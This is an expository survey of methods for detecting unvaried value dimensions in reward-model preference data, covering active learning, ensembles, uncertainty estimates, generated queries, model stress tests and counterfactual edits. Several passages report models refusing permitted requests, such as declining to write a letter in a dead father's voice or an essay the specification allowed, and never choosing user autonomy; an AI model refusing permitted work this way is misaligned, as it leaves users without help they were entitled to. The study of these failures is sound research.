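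Two versions of D-optimal selection did best and gave the most stable results. The standard version maximises the information in the new batch alone, while the "past-aware" version also counts the information from earlier labels. Only the past-aware version would direct new labels towards a feature that the earlier data had missed. Both versions did well, which suggests that filling such gaps was not the main source of the improvement.

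The study also tried pairs in which the two replies answered different prompts, and this generally made labelling more efficient. Such pairs could help when every bereavement reply is secular but replies to other prompts are religious, because they would vary the religious framing. But they would also vary the question, so a person's preference between a condolence message and an explanation of Easter might reflect many differences other than religious framing.

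Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D-optimal selection for considering only how uncertain a score difference is. If a difference lies between 2 and 8, the uncertainty is large but the preferred reply is clear. If it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the uncertainty is smaller but the preference is unknown. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

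width of uncertainty − |estimated score difference|

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its confidence interval. An unvaried dimension would still get priority at first, since its width is very large. Once it was clear which reply people preferred, the rule would move on. That makes sense for ranking replies, but a developer who wants to know how much warmth people would give up for a religious reply needs more labels.

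On Anthropic's data, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives did, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early on but then stalled, and Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to the method not using the labels it collected. Their greedy rule also did better on average when the reward models picked the best of eight new replies, but its advantage over D-optimal selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

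Zhao and Jun's theory shows how the pool limits active learning. They prove that if no labelled pair differs along some direction, moving the weights along that direction can reverse the preference in an unlabelled pair. The theorem assumes that the full pool varies in every direction, so some pair in it would expose the problem. If the pool lacked religious replies, a method could rank every pair in the pool correctly, which is the paper's goal, and still have an arbitrary weight on religious framing.

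A developer might save money by having another language model label the new pairs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study how to choose pairs when such a judge's preferences differ from people's. They model the log-odds of the judge's choice as people's preference plus a deviation:

log-odds of the judge's choice = X·θ + W·a

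Here X describes the difference between the replies, θ gives people's weights, W describes the features that may bias the judge, and a gives the sizes of those biases. Du and colleagues subtract the information that the biases make unusable and give more weight to errors that would change which replies a chatbot produces.

The formula implies that an AI judge can't fill a gap in the human labels by itself. Suppose the human-labeled comparisons never vary religious framing, and the judge may have its own bias about religion. The judge's choices between spiritual and secular replies determine only the sum of its bias and the weight people put on religious framing. A judge that scores prayers lower gives the same labels whether or not people dislike prayers. The developer would need human labels on comparisons between spiritual and secular replies to separate the bias from people's weight.

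Du and colleagues tested their method on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, using 17 AI judges, between 32 and 512 human labels, and between 256 and 1,024 labels from the judge. They measured error as the gap between the choices that a learned reward would produce and those under a reference reward fitted to separate human data. Their method's error was 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal selection. But accuracy on held-out human choices was nearly the same, at 58.3% for their method and 58.2% for both D-optimal and random selection. The past-aware version of D-optimal selection again did about as well as the standard one.

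This experiment was even less suited to finding a missing dimension. The researchers used earlier labels to compress the features into two numbers for people's preferences and two for each judge's deviations. A difference that those labels never covered might be lost in the compression. The reference reward also came from existing data, so it could have the same gap. The theory assumes that the labels provide some information in every direction. The weighting by effect on the chatbot also gives no weight to a dimension on which none of the chatbot's candidate replies differ.

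None of these three papers withheld a whole dimension from the starting labels and checked whether the method found it in the pool. To run this fairly simple test, a researcher could remove every pair that varies religious framing from the starting data, leave a few hundred in a large pool, and count how many of them the method chose compared with random selection. The published results show that active learning can make labelling more efficient, which is only indirect evidence that it can find gaps.

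### Disagreement between reward models

D-optimal selection treats the last layer of a neural reward model as a linear model. Another approach is to train several reward models on the same task (an ensemble) and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing information. If the data don't determine how much people value religious framing, the hope is that the models will give it different weights.

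Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They made copies of a small language model, gave each one a new random final layer, and trained the copies on different samples of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step of an active learning run, they drew 16 pairs at random and labelled the one their rule scored as most informative, for a total of 4,096 labels. Neither of the two rules that used the ensemble of copies significantly outperformed random selection.

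To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error rose from 0.25 with three models to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 models, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they shared a pretrained starting point. They also noted that the pool might have limited active learning, and that new pairs of summaries might have been more informative.

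Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspicion about pretraining. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time. Models built from the same pretrained version agreed more often.

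The ensembles with varied pretraining also picked better summaries. When the largest of these reward models chose the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting language model 90% of the time with varied pretraining, 87.3% when only the fine-tuning varied, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A bigger reward model judged these comparisons.

Even so, all the models in an ensemble could share the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries also doubled in length. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because its models all scored them as improvements. These features varied somewhat in the data, so the study didn't test a dimension that never varied, but it shows that agreement among the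 models is weak evidence that people's labels have settled a question.

### Why models can agree without evidence

Suppose five reward models share a representation in which a prayer scores 0.8 for warmth. Training on labels for secular replies gave them weights on warmth between 1.9 and 2.1, so the prayer's warmth adds between 1.52 and 1.68 to its score. The models agree closely on this amount because the labels determined the weight on warmth, even though nobody compared a prayer with anything else.

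Training each model on a different random sample of the comparisons doesn't solve this. If religious framing never varies in the full dataset, it never varies in any sample from it. A penalty on large weights can make the problem worse, since it pulls every model's weight on an isolated unvaried feature towards zero. The models' agreement then looks like strong evidence that people don't care about that feature.

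Models from separate pretraining runs have different representations, but they can still learn similar associations if the runs use similar text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their models on different samples of the same web text. They attribute the shared failures to distance from the training data, as reinforcement learning moved the chatbot towards outputs where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

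A more varied ensemble might reveal differences in values that reward models inherit from their base models. Christian and colleagues followed up their finding about "Love" and "Freedom" by testing ten leading reward models on 54 variations of the question. They used an established list of words about agency, such as success and ability, and communion, such as friendship and family. For prompts about the greatest thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models before any preference training.

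The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, offsetting most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another group showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the language model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

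The narrowing suggests that the preference data contained some information about agency and communion. Even so, an ensemble built only on Llama could agree on "Freedom" because every member inherited that preference from Llama. A developer who added Gemma would see disagreement.

Comparing model families can also reveal a contrast without a list of values. Christian and colleagues searched the roughly 85,500 vocabulary entries that Llama and Gemma share for the answers whose probabilities differed most in a way that would affect the models' output. "Freedom" ranked first for Llama, and "Love" ranked second for Gemma, after a formatting symbol. The researchers had already noticed these two words in earlier work, but the search didn't depend on them. A developer could run a similar search on two reward models trained on the same comparisons, then check whether the dataset varied the values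 on which they disagreed.

This would miss any value the model families agree on. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of 21 language models gave secular-rational answers in English, so reward models built on several of them might all favour secular replies. Single words also can't express every difference between two condolence messages.

### Current measures of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, tests several newer ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. One trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared language model and penalises each network for moving far from its own random starting weights. If a feature never varies in the training data, the networks keep their different starting weights on it, so they still disagree about it after training.

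Another method puts a single linear layer on the language model's representation z and calculates the uncertainty about a reply's score as

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The matrix H sums the products of the feature differences in the training pairs and adds a ridge. It is like the Fisher information matrix without the factor p(1 − p). If H has an entry of 10.01 for a feature that the labels cover and 0.01 for one that never varied, a value of 1 contributes an uncertainty of 0.32 on the covered feature and 10 on the unvaried one. This method therefore doesn't rely on several models disagreeing by chance.

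However, *RewardUQ*'s method would make some comparisons look more uncertain than they are, because it compares the highest plausible score of one reply with the lowest plausible score of the other. Two prayers would both have very uncertain scores, so the comparison between them would look uncertain too, even though their religious framing cancels out. To find gaps, a developer should instead calculate the uncertainty of the difference between the two replies' features.

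The researchers trained models on three public preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. The linear method did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when the training data was UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, and larger models tended to be overconfident.

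The test gave higher scores to models that were confident when right and uncertain when wrong. That is useful, but RewardBench doesn't withhold a value from training and then reintroduce it, so a model could do well on average and still be confidently wrong about the few comparisons that involve religion. Starting from an existing reward model might make such a gap harder to see, since the new model would inherit the old one's representation and any omissions from its training data.

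### Training models to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to produce different explanations of the same labels. In their example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can get every label right by recognising either the animal or the background. In an ordinary ensemble, separately trained classifiers disagree only by chance, so they may all learn whichever is easier.

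The method, DivDis, gives a single network two or more outputs, called heads. Each head must predict the training labels correctly. The network also sees unlabelled photographs, and training reduces the statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on them:

loss = errors on labelled data + λ × mutual information between heads on unlabelled data

The number λ controls how strongly training favours independence between the heads' predictions. A further term discourages each head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled photograph. Lee and colleagues aim for independent rather than opposite predictions because a head that always reverses another's answer still relies on the same features. If the unlabelled photographs include cows on sand, one head can learn to classify by the animal and the other by the background.

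In the second stage, a person labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that does best. In tasks where the misleading feature matched the correct label perfectly in training, DivDis with four new labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned the model with 128.

The same idea could apply to preferences, although the paper tested it on image and text classification. Suppose the labelled pairs contain only secular replies, and people choose the warmer one. The unlabelled pairs include spiritual replies, and warmth varies independently of religious framing. One head could follow warmth alone while another also put a large weight on framing. Both would predict the original labels equally well, because framing cancels when both replies are secular. A person could then look at the pairs on which the heads disagreed.

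The unlabelled data must therefore contain pairs that differ in the missing dimension. If that dimension was confounded with another in training, some pairs must also break the pattern, for example by matching a spiritual reply with a longer secular one. Nobody needs to identify these pairs or name the dimension in advance. But if all the unlabelled replies come from the same secular chatbot as the training data, no two heads' predictions can differ because of religious framing. Text written by people, or replies from models that tend to respond differently, would provide more variation.

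Varied text doesn't ensure that the heads will find the right contrast. If the unlabelled replies also differ in length, formatting and use of verse, a network's two heads might disagree about any of these rather than about religious framing. More heads could cover more possibilities, but people would then have more disagreements to judge. When people want different things, keeping the head that best matches a few labels could mean adopting the preferences of whoever supplied them. For religious framing, it would be better to ask many people about the disputed pairs and keep both explanations if each suits some of them.

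## Experiments on generating new cases to judge

If every reply in the pool is secular, a learner can't select a spiritual one, but it might be able to construct one. In query synthesis, the learner builds new examples for people to label instead of picking them from a collection. Its queries are then limited by which examples it can build and whether people can judge them.

### Early work on constructed queries

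*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that identify an unknown concept by asking a teacher questions. In a membership query, the learner constructs an example and asks whether it belongs to the concept. Suppose the concept is the set of strings with an even number of 1s, and every string collected so far consists only of 0s. All of those strings belong, so the collection can't show that 1s matter. The learner can find out by asking about the string 01, but only because it already knows that strings may contain 1s.

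Freund, Seung and colleagues noted in the early 1990s that constructed queries make it possible to learn some logical functions and simple automata that can't be learned efficiently from random examples. But each result covered only one class of concept, so they were unsure how relevant the results were in general. Baum and Lang had early success with constructed queries when the teacher was an artificial neural network. Constructed queries worked well on the larger networks they tried, whereas standard training with random examples still fitted only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing.

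Problems arose when people took over as teachers. Angluin and co-authors later recounted that Lang and Baum had a learner construct images of handwritten digits, and that people couldn't label some of them, such as a blur between a 5 and a 7. Asking about that image made sense because it lay near the boundary between two categories, but nobody writes the shapes along that boundary. People might find it just as hard to judge a reply halfway between a prayer and a list of bereavement services.

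### Labelling behaviour that never happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tried to keep constructed examples recognisable by building them with a model of the environment. They illustrate their method, ReQueST, with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill the people on its track unless someone diverts it. Suppose that in every training case either one of the two tracks is empty or fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. Someone who wants the fewest deaths and someone who would never divert a train towards a person then give the same answer every time, so the labels can't distinguish their views. A constructed case with five people on the current track and one on the other would distinguish them.

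ReQueST starts with a generative model, usually trained on recordings of random actions. One part of it produces starting situations, and another predicts what follows each action. The method then searches for a sequence of situations and actions τ, called a trajectory, that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures how useful a label for the trajectory would be, p is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ controls how realistic the trajectory must be. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The method then retrains four neural networks on all the labels so far and uses their average prediction as the reward model. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with what the queries reveal about the reward model. An agent uses the learned reward only after the cycle ends.

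Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, each of which produces its own queries. They use one to find trajectories on which the four networks disagree, another to find those with the highest predicted reward, a third to find those with the lowest, and the last to find those unlike any that the person has labelled.

The two versions based on predicted reward address a weakness of ensembles, whose members can all make the same confident prediction without evidence. In one task, an agent had to cross a map to a goal. The demonstrations contained neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so the reward model extrapolated that positions even further in that direction would also be good. The first trajectories built for high reward therefore went to the upper right corner, where the user labelled them neutral.

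The same thing could happen with condolence messages. If a reward model had an accidental weight of 3 on religious framing, the highest-scoring reply a generator could write would be a sermon, and people would see it before deployment. If the weight were −5, a prayer would be among the lowest-scoring replies. A weight near zero in all four networks would be harder to expose, because religion wouldn't affect which replies scored highest or lowest and the networks wouldn't disagree about it. Only the search for novelty might find it, if the representation places prayers far from secular replies.

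### What the experiments measured

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. A program that knew the correct answers stood in for the person. In the first task, a classifier had to recognise handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test only 0 to 4. The second was the map task, which also had a trap in the upper right. The agent started in the lower left during training, far from the trap, and in the upper right during the test. The third was a car-racing video game with the same conditions in training and test.

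Two comparison methods were limited to queries about situations that arose in the training environment. One acted to maximise the current learned reward, and the other acted at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. On the map, its reward model recognised every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods' reward models recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time.

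The researchers call the map result unsurprising, because they designed the task so that an agent in training would rarely come near the trap. When they evaluated the digit and map tasks under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. They also tried asking about random samples from the generative model. ReQueST clearly beat this approach in car racing, but in the two tasks with something missing from training it mainly learned faster. Much of its advantage in those two tasks seems to have come from having a generator, and less from the four criteria.

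The need for realism differed between tasks. On the map, the method worked with λ at zero, so its queries could include a jump from the starting point to anywhere. In car racing, unconstrained trajectories were incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues began each one from a real situation and kept to moves that the generative model predicted. A developer looking for a missing dimension needs unfamiliar examples, but examples too far from the familiar ones bring back the problem of the blurred digits.

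### Whether the generator could produce something new

None of the three tasks required the generator to produce a kind of case that was new to it. For the digit task, Reddy and colleagues trained the image generator on all ten digits, including the 0s to 4s that were absent from the training environment. For the map task, they wrote the rule of motion by hand, and the method could pick any pair of coordinates. The trap was a region of the map, and the simulated user was given its location. In car racing, the training and test environments didn't differ.

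ReQueST therefore showed that a method can find something missing from the labels if the generator can already produce it. A generator that can write only secular replies is no more help than a pool of secular replies, whichever J the method uses. Similarly, a robot's generator trained only on dirt and grass would have difficulty depicting lava.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the approach with real people in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects objects. The researchers trained a simulator on 160 hours of safe exploration by people, who also gave 10 hours of feedback on hypothetical behaviour. The agent learned the task with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents during training than a standard algorithm. This shows that people can judge simulated scenes well enough for their feedback to be useful. But the researchers knew what the hazards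 were, and a simulator trained on safe exploration might depict an unfamiliar hazard badly or not at all.

### Language models as authors of test cases

A language model can generate a far broader range of cases, since its training text includes prayers, sermons and much else that a preference dataset may lack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. This found tens of thousands of them, including some that earlier manual testing had missed. The paper says the method isn't guaranteed to find every critical oversight. A classifier for offensive language would not flag a secular condolence message, even if it suited the mourner poorly.

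*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for problems in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. It used disagreement between models instead of the classifier.

Their scenarios started from a list of 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had drawn from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. They then prompted Claude to name the values the assistant had expressed in each conversation, using one to four words per value. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of these conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, but three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% (fewer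 than about 125 conversations). The rarer values included filial piety and national security.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from this list. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's question that would force a reply to trade one value against the other. It then wrote two more versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the values. In one question, built from "task adherence" and "business optimization", the user asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers used three models to write the questions because each tended to produce different topics. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

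Random pairing selects helpfulness no more often than a value Claude rarely expressed, and each value should appear in about 90 pairs. But the list allows nearly 5.5 million pairs, so any particular conflict, such as spiritual comfort against practical help, had less than a 3% chance of selection. Coverage is better than this figure suggests because the list contains near-synonyms.

### Disagreement as the signal

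Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each question. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus outlined seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme support (6), and then matched every reply to one of them. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve positions on whichever value divided the models more. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or above as high. Six replies at 1 and six at 4 would score exactly 1.5. A single reply at 6 with the other eleven at 2 would score only 1.1, so the researchers searched separately for cases where one model differed from the rest.

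At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement across all twelve models.

In one published example, a user asks for a letter in the voice of their late father, with his nickname for them and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as the father, and their replies differed greatly from those of most other models. If a developer had sampled condolence replies only from those three, both replies in every pair might have made the same choice about whether to speak as the dead person. People could not then have shown whether they would find such a letter comforting or disturbing. The question came from a pair of listed values, but nobody had to list the choice of whether to write as the father beforehand.

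### How often disagreement exposed a gap

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, using OpenAI's, the only detailed public one they found. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table shows the majority verdicts on 1,000 scenarios from each group, with ambiguous replies counted as non-compliant.

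| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the 5 OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Only some comply | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers focus on scenarios where no model complies, because a varied set of replies should normally include an acceptable one. No model complied in 9.7% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The researchers read examples and found contradictions. In some cases, answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. Their summary of the study reports "thousands of cases" of direct contradictions or ambiguities.

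The 17.9% of cases in which replies differed but all complied with the specification may be closer to a missing value dimension. In one, a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing. The specification didn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI may have meant to leave some of these choices open, so 17.9% is an upper estimate of how often the specification omitted something important. In the 77% where only some models complied, the specification favoured some replies over others, and the fault probably lay more with the models.

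All these figures depend heavily on the judges. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and the 9.7% would have been 49.4% if an objection from any one judge had been enough. Some of their disagreements were informative. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted a reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories was inaccurate.

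A preference dataset could vary a dimension that the specification omits, or never vary one that the specification describes in detail. Gaps in the specification can still affect the labels. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or give too little guidance, annotators and training algorithms have to use their own discretion in ranking outputs. To connect gaps in the specification with unvaried dimensions in the data, a developer could take replies from opposite ends of a spectrum and ask people to compare them.

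A successor, *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), searches for categories of query, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to break its specification. The categories are meant to be broad enough to occur in real use and specific enough to trigger the failure reliably. Such descriptions would be easier to act on than thousands of separate prompts. However, the search requires a written principle for the model to break, so it can find unexpected situations in which the model violates a known value but would miss a value that nobody wrote down.

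### When models agree and people don't

Disagreement between models can't reveal a dimension on which they all make the same choice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe a case where OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view. Because the models hardly disagreed, only comparing their responses with the specification exposed the conflict.

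Such cases may be common. If no OpenAI model complied in 1.1% of the 410,000 scenarios, that would be about 4,500 shared failures. The same calculation gives about 1,300 for the set with high disagreement among those models, using its rate of 5.1% and its 26,295 scenarios. The smaller set excludes near-duplicates, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but a good portion of the shared failures probably occurred where the models disagreed little.

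Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, compared how 1,649 adults in the United States and language models from six developers responded to ten dilemmas. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day. The assistant can write the letter as asked, which favours autonomy, or talk through the user's finances first.

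None of the 23 models in the main comparison put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the people did. In the two low-stakes dilemmas about autonomy, people chose it 54% of the time. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Meta never chose it in about 40 usable answers each, and DeepSeek's chose it once in 35. A disagreement score based on those four models would have been close to zero, although people split almost evenly. Adding Anthropic's and xAI's newest models would have raised the score, since they chose autonomy 28% and 33% of the time.

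Older models would also have helped, because they differed more than the newest ones do. The oldest version from each developer chose autonomy in 14% to 67% of its usable answers to the same dilemmas. A developer who uses disagreement to look for gaps may want to keep some old models in the comparison. If developers' models continue to converge, disagreement between them will become a weaker signal of gaps, even if people's values stay as varied.

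Mitic and colleagues chose the five values in advance and wrote the options themselves, so they didn't discover autonomy by this method. They also recruited only Americans. Their results show that models can be unanimous where people are divided, but someone has to ask people about the right dimension to find the division.

### What one assistant's conversations leave out

The list behind the stress test has a similar limit. Huang and colleagues used Claude to catalogue, in short English phrases, the values it had expressed in conversations, so the list couldn't include a value it never expressed. For privacy, they also removed anything found in only one or a few conversations. The method requires a deployed assistant, so it can help with a developer's next model but not with its first release.

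The catalogue is still broad. Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent for every value in Shalom Schwartz's and Milton Rokeach's established psychological inventories, and one of its categories is spiritual fulfilment. A stress test based on it could therefore cover the contrast between secular and religious condolences. Huang and colleagues also listed 2,483 values that users stated explicitly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues drew on the assistant's list, but a developer could start from values that appear only on the users' list, since these may be values that people care about and the assistant's replies never offer. However, people may never mention such a value if they don't expect a chatbot to offer it.

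A language model may not need a complete list, because the vast range of human writing it was trained on may cover values that a preference dataset lacks. Negatively correlated sampling supports this, since it drew out traditional replies that models rarely wrote by default. In that respect, language models have an advantage over ReQueST's generators, which learned from a single environment or followed a rule written for it.

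But a model may know of a dimension and still not use it when writing cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues note that their scenarios underrepresent serious biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many requests to write them. A model may also fall back on familiar contrasts. Seeding it with unusual pairs of values makes this less likely, but the cases then depend again on the list of values.

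The seven-point spectrums could also help find responses that no model gives. The researchers used them to score disagreement, so a scenario in which all twelve replies were rated 1 would score zero and be dropped. But Claude 4 Opus would already have outlined strategies for positions 2 to 6, which no model took. A developer could have a model write full replies for these empty positions and ask people to compare them with the usual answer. This would find gaps that the disagreement score misses, as long as one of the two seed values brought the missing dimension into the question.

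## Experiments on editing examples one attribute at a time

When a model writes a new reply for an empty position on a spectrum, the reply may also differ from the others in length or warmth. In that case, people's choices won't show which difference mattered to them. Counterfactual augmentation starts from an existing example instead. A person or language model changes one attribute, keeps the rest the same, and adds the edited copy to the dataset.

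### How an edit adds variation

Suppose every condolence reply in a dataset is secular. An editor takes one and replaces its sentence about time healing with one about faith, keeping the length and warmth the same. The original and the edited copy form a new pair that differs only in religious framing, so its label gives information about the weight on that attribute, which the earlier pairs left undetermined.

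Edits can also separate confounded dimensions. If the original labels determined only the sum of the weights on length and framing, labels on pairs that differ only in framing determine the framing weight, and subtracting it from the sum gives the length weight. Edits can therefore repair failures of positivity (the requirement that every relevant combination of attributes has some chance of appearing), at least for the attributes that someone thinks to edit.

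The new pair still needs a label. A developer can ask people which version they prefer, or assign the label automatically by assuming that one version is better. In early work on text classification, people instead edited an example just enough to change its correct label.

### A linear model of complete and incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021) analysed that approach in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their results concern classifiers and predate the approach's use in reward models, but they show what happens when editors change only some of the features that matter.

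In their model, each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two groups of features. The robust features have the same relationship to the label in training and in later use, while the relationship between the spurious features and the label can change. Given the label, both groups follow normal distributions:

robust features ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I), spurious features ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I)

Here μ_r and μ_s are lists of averages, and I is the identity matrix, so the noise is independent across features. A linear model fitted by least squares to unlimited data of this kind puts weight on both groups, because both predict the label.

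A complete edit moves the robust features by −2yμ_r, to the mirror-image position for the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each original and its edited copy then have the same spurious features but opposite labels, so the spurious features no longer predict the label. Joshi and He show that least squares then gives those features zero weight and recovers the ideal weights on the robust features, even though the editor never had to identify the spurious ones.

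An incomplete edit changes only some of the robust features. The others stay the same while the label flips, so they stop predicting the label and the fitted model gives them zero weight, as it does the spurious features.

Joshi and He measure the damage as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the ideal model's, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. They set the noise variances and the lengths of μ_r and μ_s to 1, and let a be the squared length of the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features. Their proposition is that incomplete edits do worse than no augmentation when a is below (1 + √13)/6 (about 0.767).

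Solving the least-squares equations for the model as described gives a lower threshold, a = 0.5. At that value, the error with incomplete edits, (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), equals the error without augmentation, 1/6. With either threshold, editing a small share of the robust features increases the error. If a is 0.25, the error is 0.3, nearly twice the error without edits.

### Edits to sentences

Joshi and He then tested real edits on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One example describes two children eating a pizza, so the statement that two children are eating something follows. An editor can make that statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

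They sorted existing edits into six types and trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and an edited copy of each. A baseline used the same number of unedited examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation | Words deleted |
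|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions had 79.3% accuracy on insertions but 55.0% on negations, 14 points below the baseline. Training on phrase replacements generalized better, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of that category. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on some types of edit improved accuracy on types the model hadn't seen. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%, but training on negations slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases.

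Joshi and He started with insertions alone and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on a separate collection of inference problems rose with the number of edit types. But collecting more edits from the same people didn't add variety fast enough. Above roughly 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better results on that collection than edited data of the same size.

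Editors can also introduce new correlations. They often made a sentence false by adding a word like "not", so negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data were right 49.6% of the time in one test, compared with 57.5% for models trained on unedited data. In another test, the figures were 55.7% and 63.3%.

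The mechanism works differently in preference data. In Joshi and He's model, an unedited feature appears in two examples with opposite labels, which is evidence that the feature is irrelevant. In a preference dataset, the original and its edited copy are in the same pair, so the unedited feature cancels out. For a linear Bradley–Terry model, editing replies for accuracy therefore does not help determine the weight on religious framing. The risk of wrongly setting that weight to zero comes from a different kind of example, which recent methods for reward models add deliberately.

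### Rubrics for reward models

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, uses edited examples to stop reward models from rewarding superficial features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, from spurious attributes that merely accompany it, such as length and formatting. A developer using Crome needs to list the causal attributes but not the spurious ones.

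In Crome's main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read questions with example answers and identified five causal attributes. For each attribute, it then improved rejected answers and degraded preferred ones, with instructions to change as little else as possible. Crome labels these pairs automatically, marking an improved answer as better than its original and an original as better than its degraded copy.

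Pairs of examples that differ in only one attribute can protect against a spurious attribute that nobody named. If accurate answers in the original data are always longer, editing only accuracy separates its effect from that of length. But an edit may also change other attributes, as when making an answer clearer makes it longer.

Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, in which two answers to one question appear under an unrelated question and receive a tie label. Both are useless as answers to the new question, so differences in length or formatting shouldn't matter. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

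−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

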